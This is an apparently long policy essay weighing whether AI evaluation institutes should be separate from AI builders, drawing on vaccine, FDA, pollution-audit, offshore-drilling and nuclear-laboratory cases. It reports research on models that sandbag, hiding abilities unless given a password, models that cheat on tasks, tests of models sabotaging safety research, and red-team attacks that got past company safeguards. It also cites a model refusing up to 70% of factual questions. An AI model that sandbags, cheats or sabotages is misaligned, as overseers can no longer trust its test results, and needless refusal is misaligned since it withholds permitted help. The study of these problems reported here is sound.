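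The auditors partly supported Morris on influenza. One study found that vaccination had cut hospital admissions among trainees at a military base by 73%, but others found little or no benefit. The division's officials estimated that the vaccines were 50% to 60% effective, whereas a 1964 report from the government's disease control centre had said 20% to 25% at best. Morris therefore had good reason to call the evidence poor, though the evidence did not show that the vaccines were useless.

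This is strong evidence that the division was lenient, but weak evidence that building vaccines made it so. Companies made the influenza vaccines and the old products, and none of these used a strain the division had developed. Its scientists might have been reluctant to fail manufacturers they worked with every day, which would be closer to regulatory capture. Or they might have been more interested in research than in enforcing rules. Any AI institute that recruits mainly researchers would run the same risk.

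### The move to the FDA

In July 1972 the health department transferred the division to the FDA and renamed it the Bureau of Biologics. The National Library of Medicine describes the move as a way to resolve the tension between innovating and regulating. Another reason, perhaps the more pressing one, was that the division had failed to review whether its products worked.

The transfer put vaccine licensing under an agency whose main job was regulation, but it did not separate the people who had developed a vaccine from the people who regulated it. All 258 employees stayed on the NIH campus and kept working with the same colleagues, and the FDA and NIH belonged to the same department. By 1976 the bureau's director was Harry Meyer, who had helped invent the HPV-77 strain, and Merck was still selling a vaccine that used it.

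The new bureau reviewed the safety, effectiveness and labelling of all the older products, which the division had never done. This review is hard to credit to the transfer, because the Secretary had given NIH the power to do it in February 1972, about four months before the division moved. The new arrangement also did not protect Morris, an internal critic, who lost his job at the bureau in July 1976 after public disagreements with his superiors about influenza vaccines.

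GAO audited the bureau again eight years after the move. Its *Answers to Questions on Selected FDA Bureau of Biologics' Regulation Activities* (1980) found that the bureau was limited by a relatively weak scientific understanding of the products, the difficulty of running good trials and the large number of products on the market. Moving the bureau to a new parent agency could do little about these problems.

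### Covaxin and a shared ministry

India already had a separate vaccine regulator when it approved Covaxin, its first home-grown Covid-19 vaccine. The Indian Council of Medical Research (ICMR), a state body, developed the vaccine with a private company, Bharat Biotech, and stood to earn royalties from sales. The Central Drugs Standard Control Organisation decided whether to approve it. The two bodies had different heads, but both answered to the health ministry.

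In July 2020, before human trials had properly begun, ICMR's director general told the trial hospitals that he hoped to launch the vaccine by 15 August. The vaccine was not launched by then. The main efficacy trial started on 16 November, with a plan for 26,000 volunteers, according to *Strategy for COVID-19 vaccination in India*. On 1 January 2021 the regulator's expert committee advised the company to speed up recruitment and consider an early analysis of efficacy. The next day the same committee recommended emergency approval, and the regulator announced it on 3 January, before there were any efficacy results.

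The approval was for use "in clinical trial mode", so recipients had to give consent and clinics had to follow them up. The regulator consulted ICMR on the decision, according to *Media Reporting Relating to COVID-19 Vaccination as a Driver of Vaccine Hesitancy*, a study of Indian press coverage. The developer therefore had a say in the approval of its own vaccine, even though it was formally separate from the regulator. This may have seemed natural to the officials, because ICMR is India's leading authority on medical research and a regulator would want its advice on almost any other vaccine. A country with few AI experts could easily create the same conflict of interest by asking the laboratory that trained the national model to advise the institute that tests it.

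*Application of Traditional Vaccine Development Strategies to SARS-CoV-2* reports that the first results, announced in a press release on 3 March, put the vaccine's efficacy at 80.6%. *A Comprehensive Review on the Current Vaccines and Their Efficacies* gives the later published figure as 78%, with a 95% confidence interval from 65% to 86%. One vaccinated person in the trial had severe Covid-19, compared with 15 in the placebo group.

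The approval came during a pandemic and turned out to be right, but the regulator did not know in January that it would, and the first results were only two months away. India also had an alternative in Covishield, the Oxford–AstraZeneca vaccine, which it approved on the same day and which already had efficacy results from trials abroad. *SARS-CoV-2 Vaccination in India*, a bioethics article, calls India's approval procedures for its own vaccines "less than ideal".

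Researchers, doctors and journalists warned that the early approval could damage public confidence. The press study found eight separate reports in 117 newspaper articles that might have made readers hesitate to be vaccinated, plus four more on news websites. It did not measure whether anyone refused a vaccine as a result, so the damage to trust is plausible but unproven.

The developer, ICMR, was formally separate from the regulator but was still involved in the decision. Whether its involvement changed the decision is much less certain, because ministers wanted an Indian vaccine and could have pressed any regulator under them to approve one, even if a private company had developed it alone. A rule like the EU's for air traffic regulators, which bars instructions from a superior who also controls the service provider, would address that pressure more directly than another reorganisation.

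The United States may soon have a similar case. In May 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services announced Generation Gold Standard, a programme in which NIH is developing vaccines against influenza and coronaviruses on a government-owned platform. One of the two scientists behind it, Matthew Memoli, was then NIH's second-ranking official. The FDA, which belongs to the same department, will have to decide whether to license the vaccines. The department presented government ownership as a protection against commercial conflicts of interest, and it does remove the profit motive. But the department also announced that it was aiming for FDA approval in 2029, so the FDA's commissioner has to judge a product for which his superior, the Secretary, has already published a target date.

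### Fees and deadlines

A regulator that makes no products may still depend on money from the companies it regulates. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, drug companies pay the FDA to review their applications. In the 2025 fiscal year, the fee for an application with clinical data was about $4.3 million, and fees now cover most of the cost of reviewing drugs. In return, the FDA commits to deadlines, typically ten months for a standard review and six for a priority one. Congress renews the arrangement every five years, after the FDA negotiates its targets with industry.

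A company pays whether or not the FDA approves its drug, so no single fee depends on a favourable decision. But the agency needs the fee programme to continue, and companies that find the agency too slow or too strict can say so at the next renewal. This differs from the division's stake in HPV-77, because the FDA does not favour any particular drug and has no invention of its own to defend.

The best-known evidence of harm concerns the deadlines. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that approvals had bunched in the weeks before a deadline since the fee law took effect. The odds that a company later withdrew a drug for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high for drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline as for drugs approved at other times. The odds of a later black-box warning, the FDA's most serious kind, were 4.4 times as high.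 Both estimates were very imprecise because such events are rare, and the 95% confidence interval for withdrawals ran from 1.3 to 27.8.

FDA officials disputed the study's conclusion in the same journal, saying it had misclassified some drugs. Carpenter and his colleagues corrected their data and stood by their main finding, so the original odds ratios are best treated as rough. In 2012, Carpenter and three other co-authors published another analysis that again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline.

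The pattern does not prove that deadlines made reviewers careless. Reviewers may approve clearly good drugs early and use all the available time on drugs with doubtful evidence. Drugs approved just before a deadline would then be riskier even if reviewers were equally careful with every drug. If those drugs were also riskier than drugs approved just after a deadline, that would be stronger evidence of carelessness, since the later drugs were presumably at least as hard to judge.

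The study also provides little evidence about fees themselves, because a legislature can impose a deadline on a taxpayer-funded agency too. President Trump's 2025 order gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission 18 months to decide on a new reactor. Putting builders and evaluators in different bodies would not relieve the pressure from fees or deadlines. An AI institute funded by fees from the companies it tested would still have to keep them willing to pay, and a publicly funded institute with only a week to examine a model before its launch would still have to stop before it was sure.

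## Does separation make oversight better?

Most of the aviation, nuclear and vaccine cases are well known because something went wrong. People who look for causes after a disaster will often find a regulator with more than one job, because most regulators have more than one. Carrigan (2012), in *Structured to Fail?*, sorted 144 US federal agencies by what they did and found that 38 of the 49 with regulatory duties also ran other kinds of programmes, such as grants or research. If three disasters struck those 49 agencies at random, the chance that all three would hit agencies with mixed duties is about 47%.

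A list of dual-role failures can't establish premise 2, that a stake distorts results or trust. Better evidence would come from comparing many bodies, including those that never made the news, or from changing some evaluators' incentives and measuring the effect.

### Effort follows the reward

Economic theory offers one reason why a body with two jobs might neglect one of them. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied an employer who wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. In one of their examples, a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores may drill basic skills and neglect creative thinking, which the tests don't measure.

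The same reasoning applies to a team that ships products and also checks them. Suppose the team spends *b* hours building and *c* hours checking, and the burden of this work depends only on the total, *b* + *c*. The employer can't observe the hours. It has a rough measure of building from the products, *x* = *b* + noise, but no measure of checking. The employer pays the team *w* = *s* + *ax*, where *s* is a fixed salary and *a* is the bonus for each unit of measured building.

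Without a bonus, the team will work a normal week for its salary and divide its hours as the employer asks. With any bonus for building, an hour of building earns something extra and an hour of checking earns nothing extra, so the team stops checking. In an invented example, the product's value is *b* × *c*, where *b* is hours of building and *c* is hours of checking, so an unchecked product is worthless. A 40-hour week split evenly produces a value of 20 × 20 = 400. If a bonus leads the team to spend 50 hours building and none checking, the value is 50 × 0 = 0. The employer does best to pay no bonus, even if it can measure building perfectly.

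In a government agency, the bonus stands for whatever staff gain by releasing a system, such as promotion or a minister's praise. A new chatbot is easy to see, but a month of careful testing that finds nothing produces few visible results. The model predicts that an agency responsible for both building and testing will neglect the testing.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also asked how an employer should divide many small tasks between two equally able workers. They concluded that the employer should give one worker the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong rewards, and the other the tasks that are hard to measure, with weak rewards. In a related result, they found that the harder a worker's main job is to measure, the more private business the employer should forbid on company time. Since thorough safety evaluations are very hard to tell from superficial ones, this is an argument for keeping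 evaluators away from building.

These results assume that pay rises linearly with measured performance, measurement errors follow a bell curve, and workers dislike risk. They also assume that time spent on one task makes the other more burdensome, which is the most important assumption for AI institutes. In a more general version of the model, work on one task can instead make the other easier. If building made checking easier, a reward for building would encourage checking too, and the case for separating them would be much weaker.

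The model also explains neglect better than bias, because the worker in it doesn't care whether a check comes out well or badly. It only requires separate jobs, so two teams inside one agency would satisfy it if each had its own rewards. It supports premise 3, that separating teams within an agency doesn't solve the problem, only if the director who runs both teams gets credit for shipping and passes the pressure to ship on to them.

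### Dividing the regulators

Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, modelled a different danger, that a regulator might trade its silence for favours from the company it oversees. Assuming that regulators serve their own interests rather than the public's, they found that dividing tasks and information among several regulators can limit these deals and leave society better off.

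As a simplified example, again with invented numbers, suppose a company gains 10 by keeping two damaging facts hidden, but only 3 by hiding one if the other comes out. A single regulator who knows both facts can demand favours worth up to 10. Now suppose two regulators know one fact each, and neither can tell whether the other has found anything or will keep quiet. To be sure the company will accept, each can demand no more than 3. A government that wants to make honesty more rewarding than silence then has to offer each of the two regulators more than 3, instead of offering a single regulator more than 10.

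The saving comes from the link between the two facts. If hiding each fact were worth 5 whether or not the other came out, two regulators could demand 10 between them and the split would achieve nothing. The regulators also have to act separately, because if they bargained together they would act as a single regulator. The general result holds only for what Laffont and Martimort call safe offers, which a company accepts whatever its private circumstances.

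In a related model in *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators*, Martimort (1999) found that a company profits less from its private information under two regulators than under one, but that resources are also used less efficiently.

This theory supports separating evaluators from one another, not from builders, although it is often taken as support for separation in general. It addresses capture by industry, and a government could apply it by setting up two institutes that each saw different information about the same company, even if both also built AI systems.

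### The Gujarat experiment

The strongest causal evidence on evaluators' incentives comes from pollution control in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment run with the state's pollution regulator. Since 1996, Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly report from a private auditor. The auditor measured pollution on three visits a year, but the plant chose and paid the auditor.

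The system had strong safeguards on paper. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could audit a plant for at most three years in a row and could lose their licence for false reports. But plants in the ordinary system paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

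The sample was all 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers chose about half of them at random for a new system, which differed from the old one in four ways:

- the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random;
- a central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work;
- engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks;
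- in the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the colleges' earned more.

Towards the end, the colleges also checked plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare the two groups. Under the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the legal limit. The pattern was especially blatant for soot and dust from boilers, where auditors put 93% of plants within the limit, most of them just below it, while 59% of the colleges' readings were over it.

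The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, where the plant no longer chose or paid them and somebody might check their work. Because these were the same people, better auditing skills can't explain the change.

Pollution also fell. Six months after the last audits, average readings at plants in the new system were 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others (a standard deviation measures how widely readings normally vary). The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.02 to 0.41, and the fall was clear only for water pollution. The fall came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. This fits how the regulator punished plants, since it often threatened to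 close them, or cut off their power, when they exceeded a limit tenfold, but seldom did so for small breaches.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes caused the improvement, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Some evidence points to the accuracy bonus and the checks on auditors' readings. Reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began, although the bonus was not randomised. Auditors who had recently had a reading checked also reported more accurately at plants under the old system, perhaps because they realised that checks could happen there too. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depended on one another. Higher pay without checks, for example, would only have given auditors more money to keep or hand back to their clients.

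This is very strong evidence for premise 2, because a stake distorted results on a large scale and the distortion shrank when the stake was reduced. However, the stake was the auditors' hope of being hired again. The auditors had not built the plants and already worked for separate companies, so organisational separation had not made them honest. They also advised plants on controlling pollution, and false reports fell sharply even though the new system kept that duty. This is somewhat reassuring for an AI institute that suggests repairs to a company's safeguards, though the experiment did not test what happened when an auditor later judged its own advice.

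### American agencies with more than one purpose

Carrigan's comparison of federal agencies is more relevant to the separation argument, because it covers regulators that also have other functions. Between 2002 and 2008, the White House budget office scored almost every federal programme from 0 to 100. Carrigan took the part of the score that rated whether a programme met its goals and averaged it for each agency, weighted by funding.

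| Type of agency | Number | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation only | 11 | 63.3 |
| No regulation | 95 | 56.2 |
| Regulation and other programmes | 38 | 47.9 |

The mixed agencies scored about nine points lower than all the others taken together, and a gap that large would occur by chance less than 2% of the time. The gap was about 9.5 points after Carrigan adjusted for funding and either an agency's political leaning or its department.

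His figures do not fit the usual explanation for such a gap, which is that the other job crowds out regulation. The mixed agencies scored 49.0 on their regulatory programmes and 48.2 on the rest, so they did about equally poorly at both. Their scores also did not depend on how much of their money went on regulation. This is a problem for applying the multitask model directly to agencies, since the model predicts that one task will gain at the other's expense.

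Combining roles may instead hurt performance by forcing an agency to take conflicting stances towards the same people or companies. *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018) found that US agencies with more programmes performed worse, largely because they were more likely to face this conflict. An agency that pays a firm to expand and fines it for cutting corners has this problem. UK AISI faces a mild version when it advises a company on its safeguards and then publishes warnings about them. Writing open-source testing software doesn't create this conflict.

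There are good reasons not to attribute the nine points to combining jobs. Only 11 agencies did nothing but regulate. Politicians do not assign duties at random, and may give several to agencies whose work is already difficult. The scores came from officials of a Republican administration, and more conservative agencies scored noticeably higher, though Carrigan adjusted for this. Above all, his definition of a mixed agency includes any regulator that also gives grants or does research, whether or not it has a stake in what it regulates.

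### Deepwater Horizon

In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig that BP was leasing in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 workers and led to a spill of several million barrels of oil. The Minerals Management Service, part of the US Department of the Interior, regulated the safety of offshore drilling, but it also leased areas of seabed to oil companies and collected the government's revenue from them. Critics thought it had gone easy on the companies because more drilling meant more revenue.

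The department accepted this explanation within weeks. The Secretary of the Interior said the service had "three distinct and conflicting missions" and announced that he would break it up. A separate revenue office opened in October 2010, and a year later the department put safety and leasing in different bureaus.

Carrigan doubts that combining the jobs caused the disaster. He accepts that conflicting goals affected how the service behaved, but thinks critics exaggerated their effect and overlooked politics. In his account, the wishes of politicians and the public help decide which of an agency's goals comes first. If Congress and voters wanted more domestic oil, a separate safety bureau would have felt that pressure too, especially while it answered to the same Secretary. He also argues that jobs with conflicting aims can still need close coordination. For instance, the officials who lease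 a stretch of seabed and those who approve a well there both need to understand its geology.

His argument doesn't rule out the dual role as a cause. Political pressure and a conflict of interest can work together, since a regulator that is also responsible for revenue may find the pressure easier to accept. He does establish that the government reorganised the service before anyone had tested the explanation behind the reform.

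The government has since reversed part of this separation. By July 2026, the Interior Department had finished merging two offshore bureaus, over objections that this undid key reforms made after the spill (Stevenson, 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*). Senior lawmakers had asked for an investigation that month and warned of weaker oversight (Northey and Stevenson, 2026, *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*). In August, the acting head of the Marine Minerals Administration, who oversaw offshore leasing, was preparing to leave for the oilfield services company Halliburton (Patteson, 2026, *Trump's head of offshore leasing leaving for Halliburton*). Job moves like his raise a worry about capture whether the bureaus are joined or separate.

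Spill figures from before, during and after the split can't show whether it improved oversight either, because serious blowouts are rare and the government also tightened its drilling rules after 2010.

### What separation costs

Separation can cut a regulator off from information it needs. The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, sets interest rates and supervises banks. After the 2008 financial crisis, critics told Congress that the Fed might protect struggling banks to hide its own mistakes on interest rates. Its chairman, Ben Bernanke, and a former chairman, Paul Volcker, replied that its expertise made it uniquely qualified to oversee large banks. Other defenders said that supervision gave it data for setting rates and deciding when to lend in an emergency. Congress left supervision with the Fed but created a vice chairman position to lead it. In Carrigan's account of the debate,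 both sides had a point.

Evaluators who work in the same building as a model's builders can learn about its weaknesses through casual conversation. Once the two groups are separated, evaluators have to know what to ask for, even if they have a legal right to the builders' data.

Two bodies also need two sets of experts. In *Structuring Regulators*, Carrigan and Poole (2015) reviewed research on how governments organise regulation and found that agencies with mixed roles can suffer from unclear goals and lower motivation, but can also share information and avoid duplicated work. The Atomic Energy Commission cited the shortage of nuclear engineers as a reason not to split, and some air traffic regulators had trouble recruiting after they became separate. Staffing two bodies is hardest in a small field. If a country has 40 people who can test a frontier model properly, giving half of them to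 a second body may leave neither with a full team.

A third drawback, which Devanney described for nuclear regulators, is that people blame them for accidents but not for delay. The multitask model predicts that they will put more effort into avoiding visible accidents, which others can measure, and less into approving safe products promptly. Legislators can set deadlines, but then speed becomes the easy thing to measure. This may explain the cluster of later safety problems among drugs that the FDA approved just before its deadlines. Institutes that only publish findings mostly avoid this problem because they can't delay anything.

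Whether separation is worth its cost also depends on how much the new structure changes what people do. Carrigan and Poole found that a regulator's formal structure is often a poor guide to how it works. Where staff sit, what professions they come from and how often they move to other agencies can strengthen a reorganisation or undo it. A government could pay for two headquarters and still have staff who trained together, swap jobs and see things the same way.

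### How far premises 2 and 4 hold

Premise 2 is well supported for evaluators who depend on the people they evaluate. The Gujarat auditors misreported nearly three in ten readings, despite being legally independent and professionally qualified. The premise is less certain for evaluators who built what they are testing. The theory and Carrigan's scores both suggest that these evaluators may do their work less well, but neither measures whether they slant their results. Pride and career interests plausibly have some of the effect that fees had in Gujarat, but the size of that effect is unknown. The effect on public trust is also unknown, because none of these studies measured it.

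Premise 4, that the benefits of separation outweigh its drawbacks, is not always true. Carrigan concluded in his 2017 book that giving one regulator competing missions is sometimes better than separating them. Which is better seems to depend on how much each job relies on information from the other and how badly their aims conflict. By that test, separation looks worthwhile for an institute that certifies its own ministry's chatbot, and wasteful for one that writes testing software.

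Separation should be compared with cheaper remedies as well as with doing nothing. Duflo and colleagues estimated that the new audit system cost about $1,300 a plant and, very tentatively, that its benefits were worth $7,300. A government could likewise keep its AI institute whole and pay outsiders to repeat a random fifth of the institute's tests without warning. Gujarat had engineering colleges that already knew how to take the readings and had no business with the plants. But few countries have people outside government and the AI companies who could repeat tests of a frontier model, so a government might have to train them first.

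## The case for evaluators that also build

Many skilled testers learned by building AI systems, so a government that barred its evaluators from building them might end up with an institute that was independent but not skilled enough to rely on. If so, premise 4 of the separation argument understates the drawbacks of separation.

### Getting the most out of a model

In model testing, elicitation means drawing out everything a model can do. A tester who does it badly may report that a model lacks an ability that a determined criminal could bring out.

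UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026, measured how much the tester's effort matters by varying the number of tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) that models could use on each task. It measured skill at cyberattacks as a time horizon, which is how long a task would take a skilled person if a model completes it 80% of the time. The best models had a horizon of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. One simulated attack would take an expert roughly 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

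The smaller budget also hid how fast models were improving, because newer models made better use of extra tokens. Over the previous year, measured cyber skill improved about 60% faster at the larger budget. But on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

However, a tester doesn't need to have built anything to raise a token limit. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) deliberately used simple methods in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, the technical paper behind these results. They gave each model more tokens, had it summarise its earlier work when its memory filled up, and let it submit new answers. The tests were also cheap, averaging around $10 a run with a limit of 50 million tokens, according to UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. At that price, five attempts at each of the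 71 tasks in the institute's cyber set would cost about $3,550 per model.

Supporters of building can reply that simple methods give only a lower bound on a model's abilities, and that other parts of the job take more skill. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic claims about AI, the American non-profit evaluator METR found in 2024 that on some tasks, how testers set up a model mattered much more than which version of the model they used. Testers also need skill to avoid overestimating a model, because a tester who cannot follow what it did may mistake cheating for ability. Every model that UK AISI has checked for cheating tried to cheat by exploiting a flaw in the task or its surroundings instead of doing the work.

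The best evidence that testers need to build comes from research models. Researchers from UK AISI, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic studied sandbagging, which means hiding an ability during a test (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*). One team trained five models, two of which performed worse on some tests unless a password appeared in the question. A second team had to find those two. It could examine the models' answers and internal activity, but at first it could not train them. After up to 160 hours of work, it had classified one of the five correctly.

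The second team was then allowed to train the models. Training on a single worked example from the test restored the full ability of both sandbagging models. The team still classified only two of the five models correctly, partly because training sometimes improved the honest models too. Hidden abilities planted with a password may also be easier to recover than ones that arise on their own. Even so, testers who could train a model recovered abilities that prompting had missed. The exercise also required someone to build models with a known fault, because otherwise nobody could have checked the testers' answers.

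A company with this skill may also have a stake in the result. Before OpenAI released an open model called gpt-oss, its researchers trained a version to be as capable as possible in biology and cyberattacks, to see what a well-funded attacker could achieve. They used OpenAI's own training system and assumed an attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). They found that the model added little to existing dangers, and this finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

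The researchers who tested gpt-oss did not obviously favour their own company's model. For instance, they did not give rival open models the same training they gave gpt-oss, which made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison. But the people best equipped to run the test worked for the company that wanted to release the model. A public institute with no model to sell could run the same test, provided its staff knew how to train models and had the money to do it.

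### Hiring researchers

An institute also has to persuade people with these skills to work for a government. Researchers like to do research, and those who could only run other people's tests might prefer a company or a university. In *Our First Year* (November 2024), Ilott and Leung, then UK AISI's director and chief technology officer, described it as a "start-up in government". They were advertising jobs at the time.

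Evidence on recruitment is limited. The National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015) says that new experimental facilities attracted good scientists to the American nuclear weapons programme after test explosions ended. Nobody seems to have measured how many AI researchers would refuse to join an institute that only evaluated AI systems.

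Researchers may also neglect routine checks, as the old vaccine division's scientists may have done, especially if managers promote people for their papers. An institute can reduce this risk by making evaluation itself the subject of research. McFadyen and colleagues, for example, wrote a paper on when to stop a test, a question any tester has to answer. Work like this could attract researchers without giving the institute a product. It would appeal less to people who want the public to use what they make, and an institute may have to accept losing them.

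### Helping to fix what the tests find

A tester who has spent weeks breaking a safeguard probably knows more about its weaknesses than the people who made it. Stopping that tester from helping to fix them could leave the public at risk for longer. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* lists two purposes for the institute's safeguard work: to inform governments about risks and to help leading developers secure their systems.

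OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes one such collaboration. In May 2025, UK AISI began attacking the safeguards against biological misuse of OpenAI's models, and it continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI gave the testers unreleased prototypes, models with some guardrails removed, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor users. The two sides met about once a week. UK AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, OpenAI strengthened its safeguards in response, and the testers attacked again.

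The American institute, then called CAISI, found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. It combined them with another kind of attack that got past OpenAI's protections about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a similar collaboration. Both institutes tested several versions of its classifiers, which are programs that detect attempts to misuse a model. The company and the testers were in daily contact at critical times. One attack led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards, because a patch for that attack alone would not have stopped similar ones. Both companies had reason to praise a partnership that reflected well on them, but their accounts describe specific flaws and repairs.

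It is less clear whether UK AISI could later grade those repairs. OpenAI reports the institute's view that the safeguards were "substantially strengthened" during the collaboration. The institute was reviewing work it had helped with, although it did have evidence. By the end, finding an attack that worked across many harmful requests took sophisticated techniques, and the testers set off many warnings while developing it.

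OpenAI had improved its monitoring using attacks that UK AISI had found. A safeguard can become much better at stopping one team's attacks without becoming much better at stopping other people's, just as a model scores too well on questions it was trained on. UK AISI can credibly report that an old attack no longer works, since anyone with the same access could repeat the test, but someone else should judge whether the repaired safeguard is good enough.

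In the companies' accounts, UK AISI mostly found the weaknesses and the companies decided how to fix them. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which oversees the American weapons laboratories, helped build a safeguard. According to Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership*, the agency worked with the company on a classifier that now screens conversations with Claude for nuclear misuse. If the NNSA later tested how well Claude resists such misuse, it would be testing its own work.

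UK AISI has less of a stake when it tests these companies' models for something other than misuse. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether three Anthropic models and OpenAI's GPT-5 would sabotage safety research. The testers could read the full written reasoning of Anthropic's models but not of GPT-5, which weakened the comparison. An institute that depends on companies' cooperation may find it hard to treat them all alike.

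### Tools that everyone can use

A company that pays for a good general testing tool bears the whole cost, while its competitors share the benefit. Companies will therefore tend to make too few of these tools, and a government may have to pay for them. The main example of a publicly funded tool is UK AISI's Inspect. Ilott and Leung wrote that other governments and some leading developers were already using it in 2024, and that the institute was releasing dozens of ready-made evaluations to run on it. The institute's staff had spent thousands of hours building their own sets of tests.

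Companies do pay for some shared tools. Anthropic, for example, has published Petri, an open-source program for auditing how models behave. But a company tends to write tests with its own models in mind, which is a better argument for a public tool than a lack of private funding.

When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, one of OpenAI's tests used conversations that its red-teamers had designed to trick OpenAI's own models. Anthropic's models did better on this test than OpenAI's, as OpenAI had expected (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI disclosed the bias, which in this case favoured its competitor. An institute with no model of its own would find it easier to write a test that treated both companies alike. OpenAI also thought that more shared testing software would make such exercises easier, and named the British and American institutes as particularly useful for this.

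### How two weapons laboratories check each other

A government could also let builders evaluate, as long as they evaluate each other's work. The United States does this with nuclear warheads. The Los Alamos and Livermore laboratories both design the part of a warhead that explodes, and they competed to have their designs chosen throughout the Cold War. Test explosions showed whether a design worked. Since the country stopped those tests in 1992, the laboratories have had to rely on computer simulations, smaller experiments and reviews of each other's work.

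Each laboratory takes part in about 800 reviews a year, roughly half of them internal. The most relevant to AI institutes is a process that the laboratories and the NNSA started in 2008. Each laboratory's director must write a yearly letter assessing the weapons in the laboratory's care. The director sends questions about a weapon to a team at the other laboratory, which studies the weapon using its own computer models and reports directly to the director. The director then considers that report alongside a response from the designers at the director's own laboratory.

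The laboratories deliberately use different computer programs and different models of the physics, including how plutonium behaves under pressure. Both have more reason to trust a result if they reach similar answers by different methods, and they look for the reason if they disagree. A National Academies committee found the reviews at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, which makes the non-nuclear parts, "healthy and robust". But it also noted concerns that Los Alamos and Livermore were losing their independence, because staff moved between them and officials encouraged them to share programs.

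An invented example, based on a technique ecologists use to count animals, shows why different methods matter. Suppose two teams look for flaws in the same AI safeguard. The first finds 12 and the second finds 10, including 4 that the first also found. So the second team found a third of the first team's flaws. If it also found a third of all the flaws, there are about 30 in total. Together the teams have found 18 different flaws, so about 12 remain undiscovered.

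Now suppose the teams use the same software and have the same habits, so the first team also found 8 of the second team's 10 flaws. The same calculation gives an estimate of 15 flaws in total, of which the teams have found 14. Only one seems left to find, although the safeguard may still have 30 in all. Shared tools such as Inspect have this drawback, since two institutes that run the same tests in the same way may agree without having checked much.

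The National Academies also supported the skill argument. They recommended that Los Alamos and Livermore keep independent design teams so that each could keep reviewing the other's work, and they worried that the last people with hands-on experience of designing weapons and exploding them in tests would soon be gone. But some of their examples show the value of people who had never designed a weapon. At Sandia, a reviewer from Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment who had not worked on weapons systems caught a mathematical error that the laboratory's own reviews had missed.

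The committee's praise is only moderate evidence that the method works, because the committee relied largely on what the laboratories told it and nobody can explode a warhead to check. The annual reviews also have low stakes, since only the director uses the results and no funding depends on them. This makes it easier for the teams to be frank.

A contest in the 2000s to design a replacement warhead went less well. Each team criticised the other's design in front of defence officials before the two teams had discussed the criticisms in private. Both designs improved, but the contest left deep resentment at the laboratories, and Congress cancelled the programme. The National Academies recommended that competing teams in future discuss criticisms with each other before officials see the results.

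### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

OpenAI and Anthropic tried something similar in the summer of 2025. Each ran its internal safety tests on the other's public models, after relaxing some safeguards that would have interfered with the tests, and both published their results on 27 August. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude models followed a developer's instructions well when a user tried to override them, but were easier to talk out of their safety training than OpenAI's own reasoning models. On one set of factual questions, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's models answered more often and made more mistakes.

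Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 model behaved best, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini helped with misuse more readily. Neither company found a seriously misaligned model. Both published some results that favoured their competitor, which suggests that rivals can test each other fairly, at least in this one case.

OpenAI warned against treating the results as an exact comparison, because each company had better access to its own models and knew them better. Access also depended on goodwill. Anthropic soon withdrew access after a dispute over terms of use, reportedly unrelated to the tests, according to Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*. Anthropic has continued to test competitors' models, and that summer it ran simulations on its own models and those of five other companies, including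 OpenAI and Google DeepMind (Anthropic, 2026). Unlike in the joint tests, one company designed these tests and graded all the models.

Rivals can check each other only if they have comparable skill. Los Alamos and Livermore have it, as do a few leading AI companies. A small state laboratory testing a frontier company's model may not have it, and its mistakes would give the company an easy reason to dismiss the results.

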